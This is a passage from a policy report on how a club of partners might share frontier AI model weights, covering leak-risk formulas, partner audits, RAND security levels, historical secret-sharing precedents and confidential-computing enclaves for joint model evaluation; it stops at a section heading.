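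A risk budget works better as a ceiling, within which the club can still choose the most useful partners. Suppose one applicant has a leak risk of 2% and would bring 3 units of benefit, while four others each have a leak risk of 0.5% and would bring 1 unit. Admitting the four would bring 4 units and use slightly less of the budget than admitting the first applicant. The club should also set the ceiling according to the damage a leak would do. If p = 0.5% per member over one year, a 30% budget, perhaps tolerable for routine test results, allows 71 members, while a 1% budget, which might suit the weights of a dangerous model, allows two.

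### Why the least secure member can dominate

Members differ in how likely they are to leak, so the club has to multiply together each member's own chance of keeping the secret. Twenty members who each have a 0.1% risk of leaking in a year have a combined risk of 2%. Adding one member with a 5% risk raises it to 6.9%. That member adds as much risk as 51 members at 0.1% would, so the club can't estimate its total risk well from the risk of a "typical" member.

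An attacker who can choose a target makes the weak member matter even more. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied goods that a group provides jointly, such as a sea wall. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had assumed the group gets the sum of what its members contribute, although in some cases it gets only the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to the article writes this weakest-link rule as

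X = min(xᵢ)

In a technology club, xᵢ is the protection that member i gives the secret and X is the protection the secret actually has. Admitting an applicant as secure as the club's weakest member adds to the club's risk under the probability formula but not under the weakest-link rule. Negligence and deliberate transfer fit the probability formula better, because they arise separately within each member. Theft by a capable spy agency is closer to the weakest-link rule, because the agency can compare the members and attack the least secure one.

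In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied Hirshleifer's idea to computer security and asked how much effort each member would choose to make. Each member benefits if the system stays secure and bears the cost of its own effort. Under the weakest-link rule, effort beyond that of the least secure member is wasted, so everyone settles at or below the level preferred by the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Admitting a partner that cares little about the secret can therefore lead careful members to put in less effort too.

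Varian also showed that such a system becomes less reliable as it grows if its members' costs differ, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody for whom security is very expensive. If, for illustration, 5% of possible partners were careless, a club of 10 chosen at random would have a 40% chance of including at least one, and a club of 20 a 64% chance. Varian found no decline when members were identical. This is a good argument for strict entry standards, because a club that admits only similar partners avoids much of this decline as it grows.

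Hirshleifer argued that groups fall less far short of the ideal effort under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their own shortfall. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory with volunteers who made their choices in turn, and found that free riding was lowest under this rule.

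But a member can match the others only if it knows what they are doing. In Varian's model, there are many stable outcomes when members choose at the same time, including some with hardly any effort. When the second member can see what the first has done, the result is the best of these outcomes. Club members usually can't see one another's defences. A government that suspects its partners are careless has little reason to pay for excellent security of its own, even if its suspicion is wrong.

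A leak may come from someone who is not on the membership list. In April 2026 a small group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One person in the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that the group guessed the model's location using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it had no evidence that its core systems were affected. The breach did not require a mistake by any of the companies Anthropic had selected. A club that counts only its formal members as n will therefore underestimate its risk, so it should either count contractors separately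 or include them in the leak risk of the member that hires them.

### What exposed secrets reveal about leak risk

All of these calculations need a value for p. The best-known attempt to estimate one from history concerns conspiracies. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long large groups could hide such things as a faked moon landing. The model assumes that any one person can expose the secret, on purpose or by accident, and gives the probability of exposure among N people after t years as

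L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes's p is the risk of exposure per person per year, not per member organisation. Grimes estimated it from three exposed secrets: the National Security Agency's (NSA) internet surveillance programme PRISM, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic evidence from the FBI. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and calculated the lowest p consistent with that.

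| Exposed secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Using the lowest figure, Grimes calculated that 2,521 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure, but only 125 could keep one for a century.

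For groups as small as a technology club, this model gives nearly the same answers as the club-size formula. With 21 members at 0.5% for one year, it gives a 9.5% chance of a leak instead of 10%. It behaves oddly for huge groups because the expected number of leaks can never exceed one per unit of time. If time is counted in years, even an infinite number of people would need three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used practically the same p but counted in weeks, and estimated that about 887,000 drug company employees would reach 95% in 45 weeks. The 2016 paper's estimate for 714,000 such employees was over three years. Most of the difference comes from the change of unit, which is a good reason for a club to use the simpler club-size formula.

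The original paper also mishandled groups whose size changes. It treated the number of people left at any moment as if it had been the number all along, so the probability that a secret had already come out could fall as conspirators died. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that "You can't make a conspiracy secret again!" Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over time, which left the results for groups of constant size unchanged.

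A growing club could make the reverse mistake by applying its final size to every year. A club with 5 members in its first year, 10 in its second and 20 in its third has accumulated 35 member-years of risk, not 60. At p = 0.5%, the chance of a leak over the three years is 16%, but assuming 20 members throughout would give 26%.

The more serious criticisms concern the data. Robbins noted that Grimes's figure for PRISM was the NSA's entire workforce, when the people who knew of the programme might have numbered in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the same method gives a value of p a hundred times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argued that three unlike cases cannot support a general rate, and that the sample leaves out secrets nobody has ever discovered. Leaving them out has the opposite effect to overcounting, because it makes people seem more likely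 to leak than they are. Grimes acknowledged both uncertainties and thought that the deliberately high headcounts more than made up for any bias from studying exposed secrets. He may be right, but this can't be confirmed because nobody can count the secrets that remain hidden.

Hagen also disputed the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. An AT&T technician and two NSA employees had revealed parts of the NSA's surveillance before Edward Snowden did, but with little result, because only Snowden brought proof. A technology club is more vulnerable to leaks, because a rival doesn't have to convince the public of anything and can check stolen weights by running them. Leaks that would never have become scandals therefore still count, as do thefts by outside hackers, which Grimes left out.

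Grimes's estimates vary too widely to determine how many members a club can hold. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 people at each member have access to the secret. Each member's annual leak risk would be 0.08% under the lowest estimate and 4.8% under the highest. If the club accepted a 10% risk of a leak over one year, it could hold 128 members under the lowest estimate but only 2 under the highest. Grimes's broader conclusion, that secrets probably last because few people know them, is more useful. It implies that a club can reduce its leak risk as much by halving the number of people with access at each member as by halving the number of members.

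### Using the formula when nobody knows p

The main objection to the formula is that a club can rarely measure p, and its own record will not help much. To be 95% confident that p, the leak risk, is no higher than 0.5%, a club would need about 600 member-years without a leak. A club of 21 would take more than 28 years to reach that total. Its members' security would have to stay the same throughout, and the club would have to be sure that it had noticed every leak. An audit can improve the estimate sooner, but it also gives a range rather than an exact value.

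That range can matter more than the average. Suppose the club thinks its members' leak risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%. The average is 0.5%, which gives a limit of 21 members. But the limit would be 105 if the true value is 0.1%, and 11 if it is 0.9%. A club of 21 therefore has an even chance of running a 17% risk of a leak when it believes the risk is 10%. Since a club can admit a partner later but can't recover a leaked secret, it should plan with the higher value until it has evidence for the lower one.

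The other part of the objection is that members' risks are correlated, because they buy from the same suppliers, run the same software and face the same spy agencies. Whether this makes the formula too optimistic depends on how the club estimated p. If p already includes the common causes, the formula overstates the chance of a leak. In the extreme case where 21 members, each with a leak risk of 0.5%, either all leak or all keep the secret, the chance of a leak is 0.5%, not 10%. If the club estimated p by looking at each member's own practices, it has probably missed the common causes, and the formula without q understates the risk. The club therefore has to write down which dangers belong in p and which in q. Correlation also makes a record without leaks weaker evidence of safety, because twenty members protected by the same untested product provide only one test of it.

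With inputs this poor, it makes more sense to run the formula backwards. The club starts from the size somebody proposes and works out how secure each member would have to be:

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/(nT))

Project Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 organisations by June 2026. If Anthropic wanted to keep the chance of any leak in a year at or below 10%, a figure chosen here for illustration, each organisation's annual leak risk would have to be about 0.05%, or one leak in 1,900 years. The partners only use the model over a network, where a leak does less harm, so Anthropic might reasonably accept a 50% chance, which would allow each partner a risk of 0.35%. A 50% chance would be hard to defend if the 200 organisations held their own copies of the weights. Under the 10% target, anyone proposing such a club would have to explain why each member, with all its staff and contractors, could be expected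 to leak no more than once in 1,900 years.

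## Auditing a partner before and after admission

An audit gives the club evidence about an applicant's leak risk beyond what the applicant chooses to show. The applicant must bear most of the burden of proof. Harack and colleagues conclude that agreements to transfer knowledge or resources depend mainly on whether the receiving state can credibly show that it won't use what it receives against the sender.

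### The order of the checks

The auditors should begin with the law, because they can read it without a visit, and if the applicant fails at this stage, neither side has shown the other anything sensitive. They need to know whether the applicant's government can punish someone who passes on the club's material, and whether the offence covers contractors and foreign staff as well as officials. They also need to know whether the same government can force a company to hand the material over, because even harsh penalties for leakers give little protection if the state can take the material itself. RAND, an American research organisation, warns in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

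The auditors should next examine staff vetting, because spy agencies bribe and blackmail employees and also send their own people to apply for jobs. They should read a sample of vetting files rather than accept a certificate that vetting took place. They should also check what happens when somebody leaves. Vetting is less effective against people who talk too freely. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that experts consistently ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as the most serious threat to training methods. The experts' concerns included employees who let something slip at a conference or over dinner. Auditors can interview staff to find out whether they know what they may discuss.

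At the site inspection, the auditors compare the building with what the applicant has told them. They count the chips, try the doors and look for equipment that nobody can account for. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often make up for technical checks that are not ready. Inspectors could, for example, install cameras to check that declared chips stay in their data centre, though cameras would not detect someone copying weights over a network.

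In network testing, the club hires people to attack the applicant's systems, with permission, and report how far they got. They should look first for ordinary failures such as exposed log-ins, wrongly configured servers and forgotten copies of sensitive files. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could exploit some of these. Well-funded companies make such mistakes too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2026, before the company meant to announce it. The club should also give the testers realistic resources, because two people working for a week can't show how the applicant would cope with an attack by a spy agency.

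The auditors then check the applicant's rules on passing material to third parties. The basic rule should be that the applicant shares nothing without the consent of the member that supplied it. The applicant should list every contractor and supplier with access, and the auditors should check some of them directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what appears to be the April breach discussed earlier. It reports that a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, then used Mythos Preview and other models.

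In the same case, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks and the company learned of it from an outside tip. A rule that members must report a leak within a day therefore achieves little if they take a month to notice one. Auditors can stage a harmless theft and time how long the applicant takes to detect it and then to tell the club. The agreement should also define what members must report. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) classifies the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. A club would also want to hear about lesser events, such as a stolen log-in, while there is still time to cancel it.

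Finally, the two sides agree on repeat visits, some at short notice. A new owner, data centre or major supplier should trigger an extra visit. Because inspectors may visit only twice a year, the club also needs a safe way for the member's employees, who see the site every day, to report problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective.

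### RAND's five security levels

These checks need a standard to measure against. The best-known standard for securing model weights is RAND's scale of five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
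| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The figures for level 3 describe the syndicates. A disgruntled researcher has much less money and fewer helpers, but already has access to the building and the network.

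RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing model weights. The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker. RAND then generally assigned the defence against each method to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use it. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but less about other methods and the strongest attackers, so the evidence for levels 4 and 5 is weaker than for the others. RAND also thinks its assessments may understate the threat, because most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them.

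A member's leak risk depends on how often it is attacked as well as on its security level. RAND describes a level 4 system as one that can probably stop most standard operations by leading agencies, and it estimates that the top countries can each carry out more than 100 such operations a year. If a level 4 member stopped 99% of these operations (an invented figure) and faced ten in a year, its chance of a leak that year would be 9.6%. To turn a level into a value for p, a club therefore has to estimate how often the member will be attacked, which depends on what the member holds.

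The club has to audit training methods separately from weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues made a parallel scale for methods, because they exist in conversations, notes and people's memories as well as on servers. Their list has 44 routes by which methods could leak, including someone looking over a researcher's shoulder. A company could reasonably be at level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods, which would make it a suitable partner for one access tier but not another.

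Each level is much harder to reach than the one before. The first two levels for methods are mostly routine good practice, and level 3 adds measures such as formal document classification and a programme to detect insider threats. At levels 4 and 5, staff may have to work in isolated, shielded rooms, undergo government-standard vetting and accept limits on their travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that companies could do all of this without government help. A company may therefore be unable to reach level 4 by itself, however willing it is, so the auditors should ask what its government will provide.

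### Where AI developers stand

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most likely to supply a club's models, would probably fail a level 4 audit themselves. Security assessments had put both at or below level 3, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied their practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

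Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection is fair, since an outsider can miss defences as easily as weaknesses. But Anthropic had itself said in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown flaws, and that no leading developer met that standard. This admission is better evidence than the outside rating because companies rarely gain by admitting such things.

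*Closing the AI Security Gap* also places the leading developers at roughly level 3, with a few measures from level 4. Anthropic, for instance, allows only approved programs to run on some systems. It also limits how much data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit in the network, while level 4 requires enforcing it in hardware. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports another response to the threat. The recruits should know how spy agencies work, but an auditor can't give a lab much credit for hiring them until its defences have improved.

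A club led by these companies can't simply demand level 4 from everyone else. Under the weakest-link rule, an ally's better defences would add little if a spy agency could still steal the same model from its developer. The founders should undergo the same audit as the applicants and publish the same kind of result.

A common standard might also make the founders more willing to improve their security. Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow development. A company that does this alone may fall behind its competitors. If every member has to do it by the same date, none falls behind another member as a result, although they could still fall behind developers outside the club.

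Level 5, the top of the scale, has no settled test yet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level, argues that AI data centres need their own standard, which must let people work productively and be possible to keep up to date.

### Britain and American nuclear secrets

Governments have been judging each other's security for much longer than AI companies have. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill also promised not to pass information about the project to third parties without each other's consent. The US Congress ended most of this cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which barred sharing nuclear weapon secrets with any foreign country.

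Fear of spies was one reason Congress passed the McMahon Act. A Soviet defector had exposed a spy ring in Canada, and Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked there, went to prison in 1946. But the Act treated careful and careless allies alike, and few members of Congress knew what Roosevelt had promised Britain.

The worst leak came to light only in January 1950, when the German-born British physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. He had passed on detailed information about the atomic bomb while working at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it. British security officials had cleared Fuchs, and the Americans had relied on their word. The two governments were discussing closer cooperation when he confessed, and the talks collapsed.

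Britain tightened its checks in 1952, partly under American pressure, by introducing "positive vetting". Investigators now looked into the lives of people in the most sensitive posts instead of only searching existing files for their names. The United States still allowed only limited exchanges until 1958, which suggests that poor vetting was not the main obstacle to full sharing.

By 1958 Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, had made Washington keener to pool scientific work with its allies. Eisenhower signed a change in US law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. The new law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with countries that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, so a country without a bomb would not have qualified,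 however good its vetting.

Political need and Britain's own progress therefore seem to have led the United States to share. Better vetting probably mattered too, because the president had to find that sharing would not create an unreasonable risk, which would have been hard to defend if Britain had changed nothing after Fuchs. Auditors can learn more from the clearance that the Americans accepted without checking.

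### The AUKUS test of comparable controls

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021. It covers nuclear-powered submarines and advanced technologies, including AI. American exporters normally need a licence to send military technology abroad, and licensing delays frustrated all three governments. In December 2023 Congress told the administration to exempt Australia and Britain from most of these licences if their export controls were "comparable" to American ones and they offered a similar exemption in return.

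The State Department was not ready to certify either country in April 2024. It certified both in August, and the exemption began on 1 September. It applies only to approved users in the three countries, and exporters still need licences for a list of excluded technologies.

Australia had changed its law to meet the test. One change made it an offence to supply controlled technology without a permit to certain foreigners inside Australia. Universities complained that this would obstruct work with foreign colleagues, and the government added an exception for fundamental research.

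Congress chose who could take this test based on political need, writing it for two close allies and leaving out many other countries with strict export controls. But the test was more than a formality, because it delayed the exemption and led Australia to pass a law that it might otherwise not have passed and that placed some burden on its researchers.

The test was weaker as evidence of security in practice because it mainly compared legal systems, and Australia's new offences did not apply until March 2025, six months after the exemption began. An AI club could also publish a test and reward partners for passing it, but it should wait until the new rules are in force and then check whether people obey them.

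### Japan's security-clearance law

Many Japanese companies had no accepted way to show that their staff were trustworthy. A 2013 law had created clearances for defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism, but nearly all the holders were public servants. An engineer working on chips or cybersecurity at a private company usually had no clearance to show a foreign partner.

The Act on the Protection and Utilisation of Critical Economic Security Information came into force on 16 May 2025 to fill this gap. With the person's consent, the government checks things like their criminal record, drug use, debts and the nationality of close relatives. The company must also show that it can protect the information. Anyone who leaks it faces up to five years in prison.

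Before the law passed, Japanese companies told a government panel that foreign partners had withheld information because the companies lacked clearances. Some companies may have exaggerated because they wanted the law, but it is plausible that their own strict rules left foreign governments and contractors no choice. These accounts suggest that the lack of clearances prevented some sharing, but they don't show that partners share more now that clearances exist. Any increase would be hard to attribute to the law, because Japan has also developed closer military ties with the same countries.

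The timing suggests that political need was a major reason for cooperation here too. Japan, Britain and Italy agreed in December 2022 to develop a fighter aircraft together, well before the new clearance law, although the 2013 law already protected defence secrets. In April 2024, a month before Japan passed the new law, the AUKUS governments said they were considering working with Japan on advanced technologies. A clearance system removes one reason to refuse a partner, but other governments must still want what the partner offers.

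### What a pass is worth

None of these governments published an estimate of how often its checks would miss a weak partner. A club needs that estimate to know how much to trust a pass.

In an example with invented numbers, a candidate has a 20% chance of being weak (a 10% leak risk per year) and an 80% chance of being sound (a 0.5% leak risk per year). Its expected annual leak risk, p, is therefore 2.4%. Weak candidates pass the audit 20% of the time and sound ones 90%. The table shows the average results for 100 such candidates.

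| | Pass | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Sound | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| All candidates | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The chance that a candidate is weak after it has passed is

0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5.3%

Its expected p is then 1.0% (5.3% of 10% plus 94.7% of 0.5%). With a 10% risk budget over one year, the club-size formula allows ten such members instead of four. If the audit could identify every weak candidate, the limit would be 21. The four weak candidates that pass the audit account for slightly more than half of the remaining risk, even though 18 times as many sound ones pass.

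The audit also leads the club to refuse eight sound candidates, a third of all those it turns away. The club will probably never find out, because nobody observes how well a refused partner would have kept the secret. Auditors have a reason to refuse too many candidates if they fear blame for admitting a leaker but not for excluding a good partner.

One remedy is to tell refused candidates what was wrong and use a second audit to check the repair. Sound candidates can then clear up misunderstandings, but weak ones have to become sound. This is better than letting candidates try again without changing anything. In that case, if the second audit is independent of the first, 99% of sound candidates will pass at least one of the two, but so will 36% of weak ones, and the expected p of those admitted rises from 1.0% to about 1.3%.

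A pass also gives less assurance when more of the applicants are weak. If half were weak, an applicant who passed the same audit would still have an 18% chance of being weak, and an expected p of 2.2%. A club should therefore be careful about accepting another club's certificates, even if the auditors used identical methods.

One way to estimate the pass rates is to send auditors to a site where another team has planted faults and count how many they find. This works best if the auditors don't know which site has the planted faults. Even then, the count will overstate their ability if real weaknesses are harder to spot than planted ones.

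### Repeating the audit

A member that was sound when it joined may not stay sound. Suppose a member starts to breach the rules and each yearly audit has a 30% chance of finding out. The chance of discovering it within three years is

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ ≈ 66%

This assumes that the audits are independent, so that an auditor who missed a breach last year is no more likely than anyone else to miss it this year. In practice, the same people often return with the same checklist. Suppose instead that half of all breaches are of a kind the audit finds 60% of the time, and that it never finds the rest. The first audit still has a 30% chance of finding a breach, but three audits have only a 47% chance, and further repetition can never raise it above 50%. Changing the team and the method may improve detection more than an extra visit.

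Even good audits can be too slow to protect a particular secret. If a model loses its value after six months, auditors who visit once a year may find a breach only after the damage is done. Their visit can still prevent the next leak, and members who expect an audit may be less likely to neglect security, provided that failing it carries a penalty they care about. Automatic checks between visits, such as records of who opened which file, help protect material that loses its value quickly.

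### When a partner cannot comply at once

Some requirements take years to meet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations to plan buildings, staff vetting programmes and supplier checks long before they need them. An applicant may also need a new law, as Australia did. A club that insists on full compliance before sharing anything could wait a long time for a useful partner, and the partner would have to spend money on compliance without knowing whether it would be admitted.

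The agreement can instead tie each requirement to the access it protects. An applicant that controls its log-ins well but has no secure building might use a model over a network now, and receive the weights only after inspectors have approved the building. The club should write down the tests and dates in advance, because once a partner has joined, refusing it the next stage becomes a diplomatic insult, and officials will be tempted to accept a promise to meet the requirement instead of a passed test.

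### Auditors who may leak

An audit means more people know where a member's weaknesses are. The underlying problem is that openness may make a state less secure, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff.

Suppose eight auditors can read the detailed findings and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a year. Together they add about a 0.8% annual risk of a leak, which is more than a sound member adds in the earlier example. If the same eight audit every member, one leak can expose the whole club, so the risk belongs in q as well as p.

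The club can reduce this danger by vetting the auditors at least as strictly as the members' staff and by assigning members to separate audit teams. It can also keep the detailed findings on the member's premises and let the auditors take away only the result and a list of repairs without technical details. Some tests can run inside an enclave that reveals only the answer. But auditors who can't compare findings may miss a fault that several members share. To catch such faults, one small group could see the findings on common suppliers and designs without seeing the rest.

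Auditors also need checking for honesty and competence. A member should not choose and pay its own auditor, because an auditor who wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. The club can pay auditors from a common fund and occasionally have a second team repeat an audit without seeing the first team's results.

### Objections from sovereignty

A government may refuse to let foreigners into a sensitive laboratory, no matter how trustworthy they are. It may also object that foreign vetting rules would intrude on its citizens' privacy, or that the strongest member is using security as a pretext to learn about the country's industry. That suspicion is sometimes reasonable, since inspectors who examine a computer centre could learn a lot about what its owner is building.

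One way to protect sensitive information during an audit is managed access, which the Chemical Weapons Convention uses for inspections of sensitive sites. The host can cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers that are unrelated to the inspection. It can also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. If the host keeps inspectors out of an area, it must make every reasonable effort to address their concern another way. In an AI club, inspectors could see how a partner controls access to the shared weights but not what its researchers are doing with them.

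Managed access lets a host block parts of an audit to protect its secrets, but a dishonest partner can use the same restrictions to hide a violation. The club should therefore count any blocked part as missing evidence. If that part concerns shared material, the club should treat the audit as incomplete and keep the partner at a lower tier.

The other reply is mutual inspection, in which every member sends and receives inspectors. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 under which each country's inspectors visit the other's nuclear sites. This makes inspection less humiliating and gives each side a reason to behave reasonably, since it will be inspected too. It also lets careful members see whether the others are making an effort.

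Mutual inspection is harder between unequal partners. The United States might accept British inspectors at an American AI company but refuse those of a smaller ally whose security it doubts. The ally could nominate inspectors from a third member that both sides trust, but it would then be relying on another country's word, as the Americans relied on Britain's about Klaus Fuchs. If the ally rejects this arrangement, the club can still let it use a model over a network, which leaves less to inspect.

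## Running joint research inside secure enclaves

Unlike an audit, which helps a club judge how far it can trust the people who run a partner's computers, a secure enclave reduces how much the club has to trust them, because they can't see inside it. Members can then combine things they wouldn't hand over to each other, such as one member's model and another's secret test questions. This protection works only if the chip-maker is honest and the host can't physically tamper with the chips.

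### From start-up to the release of a key

The processor first sets aside some memory for the enclave and blocks every other program, including the operating system, from reading it. Most of a computer's memory sits on separate chips, so in the usual design the processor also encrypts whatever it sends there, with a key that no software can read. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the host can still see the pattern of memory use, though not the contents.

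As the enclave starts, the hardware measures the code it loads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the code. The hardware stores these fingerprints where later software can't rewrite them without being detected.

The chip then has to prove to a remote party that the measurement is genuine. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, fixes a signing key in each chip at the factory and never exposes it to software. The attestation contains the measurement and has a signature that traces back to this key. The remote party checks that the signature originates with the manufacturer and that the measurement matches the code it approved. It should also send a fresh random number for the chip to include in the attestation, so that the host can't replay an old one.

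The remote party releases its secrets only after these checks. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, uses a temporary key pair for this step. The enclave creates the pair and puts the public half in its attestation. A key server checks the attestation, then uses the public half to encrypt the key that unlocks the weights. Only the enclave can decrypt that key. The host relays the encrypted key and stores the encrypted weights, but can read neither.

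### From one processor to many AI chips

Large models run mostly on accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, and an enclave on the main processor doesn't automatically cover them. The H100 was NVIDIA's first accelerator with its own enclave mode. It provides an attestation separate from the main processor's, and the two chips encrypt the traffic between them. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that the hardware protects the accelerator's memory by blocking access to it, without encrypting each byte. That helps explain why calculations on the accelerator run at nearly full speed.

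Many models are too big for one accelerator. The H100 generation could protect a machine with eight accelerators only by giving the whole machine to one customer. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links among up to eight accelerators and lets the host divide a machine into smaller protected groups. Yin and Wang ran two such groups at the same time, and each could access only its own chips. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a whole rack of 72 accelerators and 36 processors, and VentureBeat describes it as the first platform to do so.

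Yin and Wang also found that a remote party can check the processor and the accelerators in the Blackwell machines, but not the host-run software that controls the switches between them. The club has to trust the host about how that software routes the traffic.

### A project with three members

Suppose one member owns a model's weights, a second owns 500 secret questions about dangerous biology, and a third has the computers. They want to know how many questions the model answers correctly. The first member won't show its weights to the others. The second worries that anyone who sees the questions could train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on them.

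The data owner writes the test program and tries it on invented questions and a stand-in model. All three members read the source code. Each then builds the program separately, and they compare the fingerprints of their builds, since whoever built the only copy could have added something that isn't in the source. The host starts the enclave. Each owner checks the attestation separately and sends its material encrypted so that only this enclave can read it. The program runs the test, sends one score to the two owners and shuts down, leaving nothing in memory.

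| Member | What it can see | What it approves | How it can stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights owner | Its own weights, the program and the score | The program and the form of the result | Withhold the key to the weights |
| Data owner | Its own questions, the program and the score | The program and the form of the result | Withhold the key to the questions |
| Host | The program, encrypted files, and the timing and volume of traffic | The program, because it runs on the host's machines | Switch off the machines |

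The owners can no longer stop the run once the enclave has their keys, unless the program needs renewed permission to continue, say every hour. The host, however, can stop the run at any time. NVIDIA excludes attacks on availability from the protections its confidential containers offer, so a club that can't tolerate an interruption needs a second site.

This arrangement can change how many members the club can hold, because a host that never has readable weights can't pass them on. If ten members all hold readable weights, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 4.9%. If only one member holds them and the other nine run them in enclaves, with a 2% chance that a flaw shared by the enclaves leaks the weights, the total risk is 2.5% (the 0.5% and 2% are invented for illustration). It would still be 2.5% with twenty hosts. But if the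 chance of a leak through a shared flaw were above 4.4%, the ten members would have a lower risk without the enclaves. That chance may grow with the number of hosts, since each one gets machines it could try to break into.

### Keys and code in Anthropic's design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave and that each party regards the others as possible attackers. Anyone with a copy of the program inside the enclave can reverse-engineer it, so it should contain no secrets of its own. The program is a general loader that fetches encrypted weights, decrypts them and runs the model, so members could approve one loader and use it for many models.

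The design allows the key server to be in three places. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but the company could use it to decrypt the weights, as could a hacker who took over the owner's administrator account and edited the access rules. In the three-member project, using the host's key service would defeat the purpose of the enclave. The owner can instead run a key server on its own machines, but then has to build it securely and connect to it over an outside network. The third option is to generate and keep the key inside an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's levels 4 and 5 as requiring this, but it is hard to engineer, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage.

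In the suggested design, the key server for especially risky models stays offline until someone needs to load the weights. A club should also remove old enclave versions from the server's approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw, pass attestation without forging anything, and receive the key.

The document covers running finished models, but not training or the connections between accelerators. It sets out design principles and does not describe a service that Anthropic operates. It also warns that a careless backup of the weights elsewhere can undo the enclave's protections.

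### The pilot with Anthropic and the British institute

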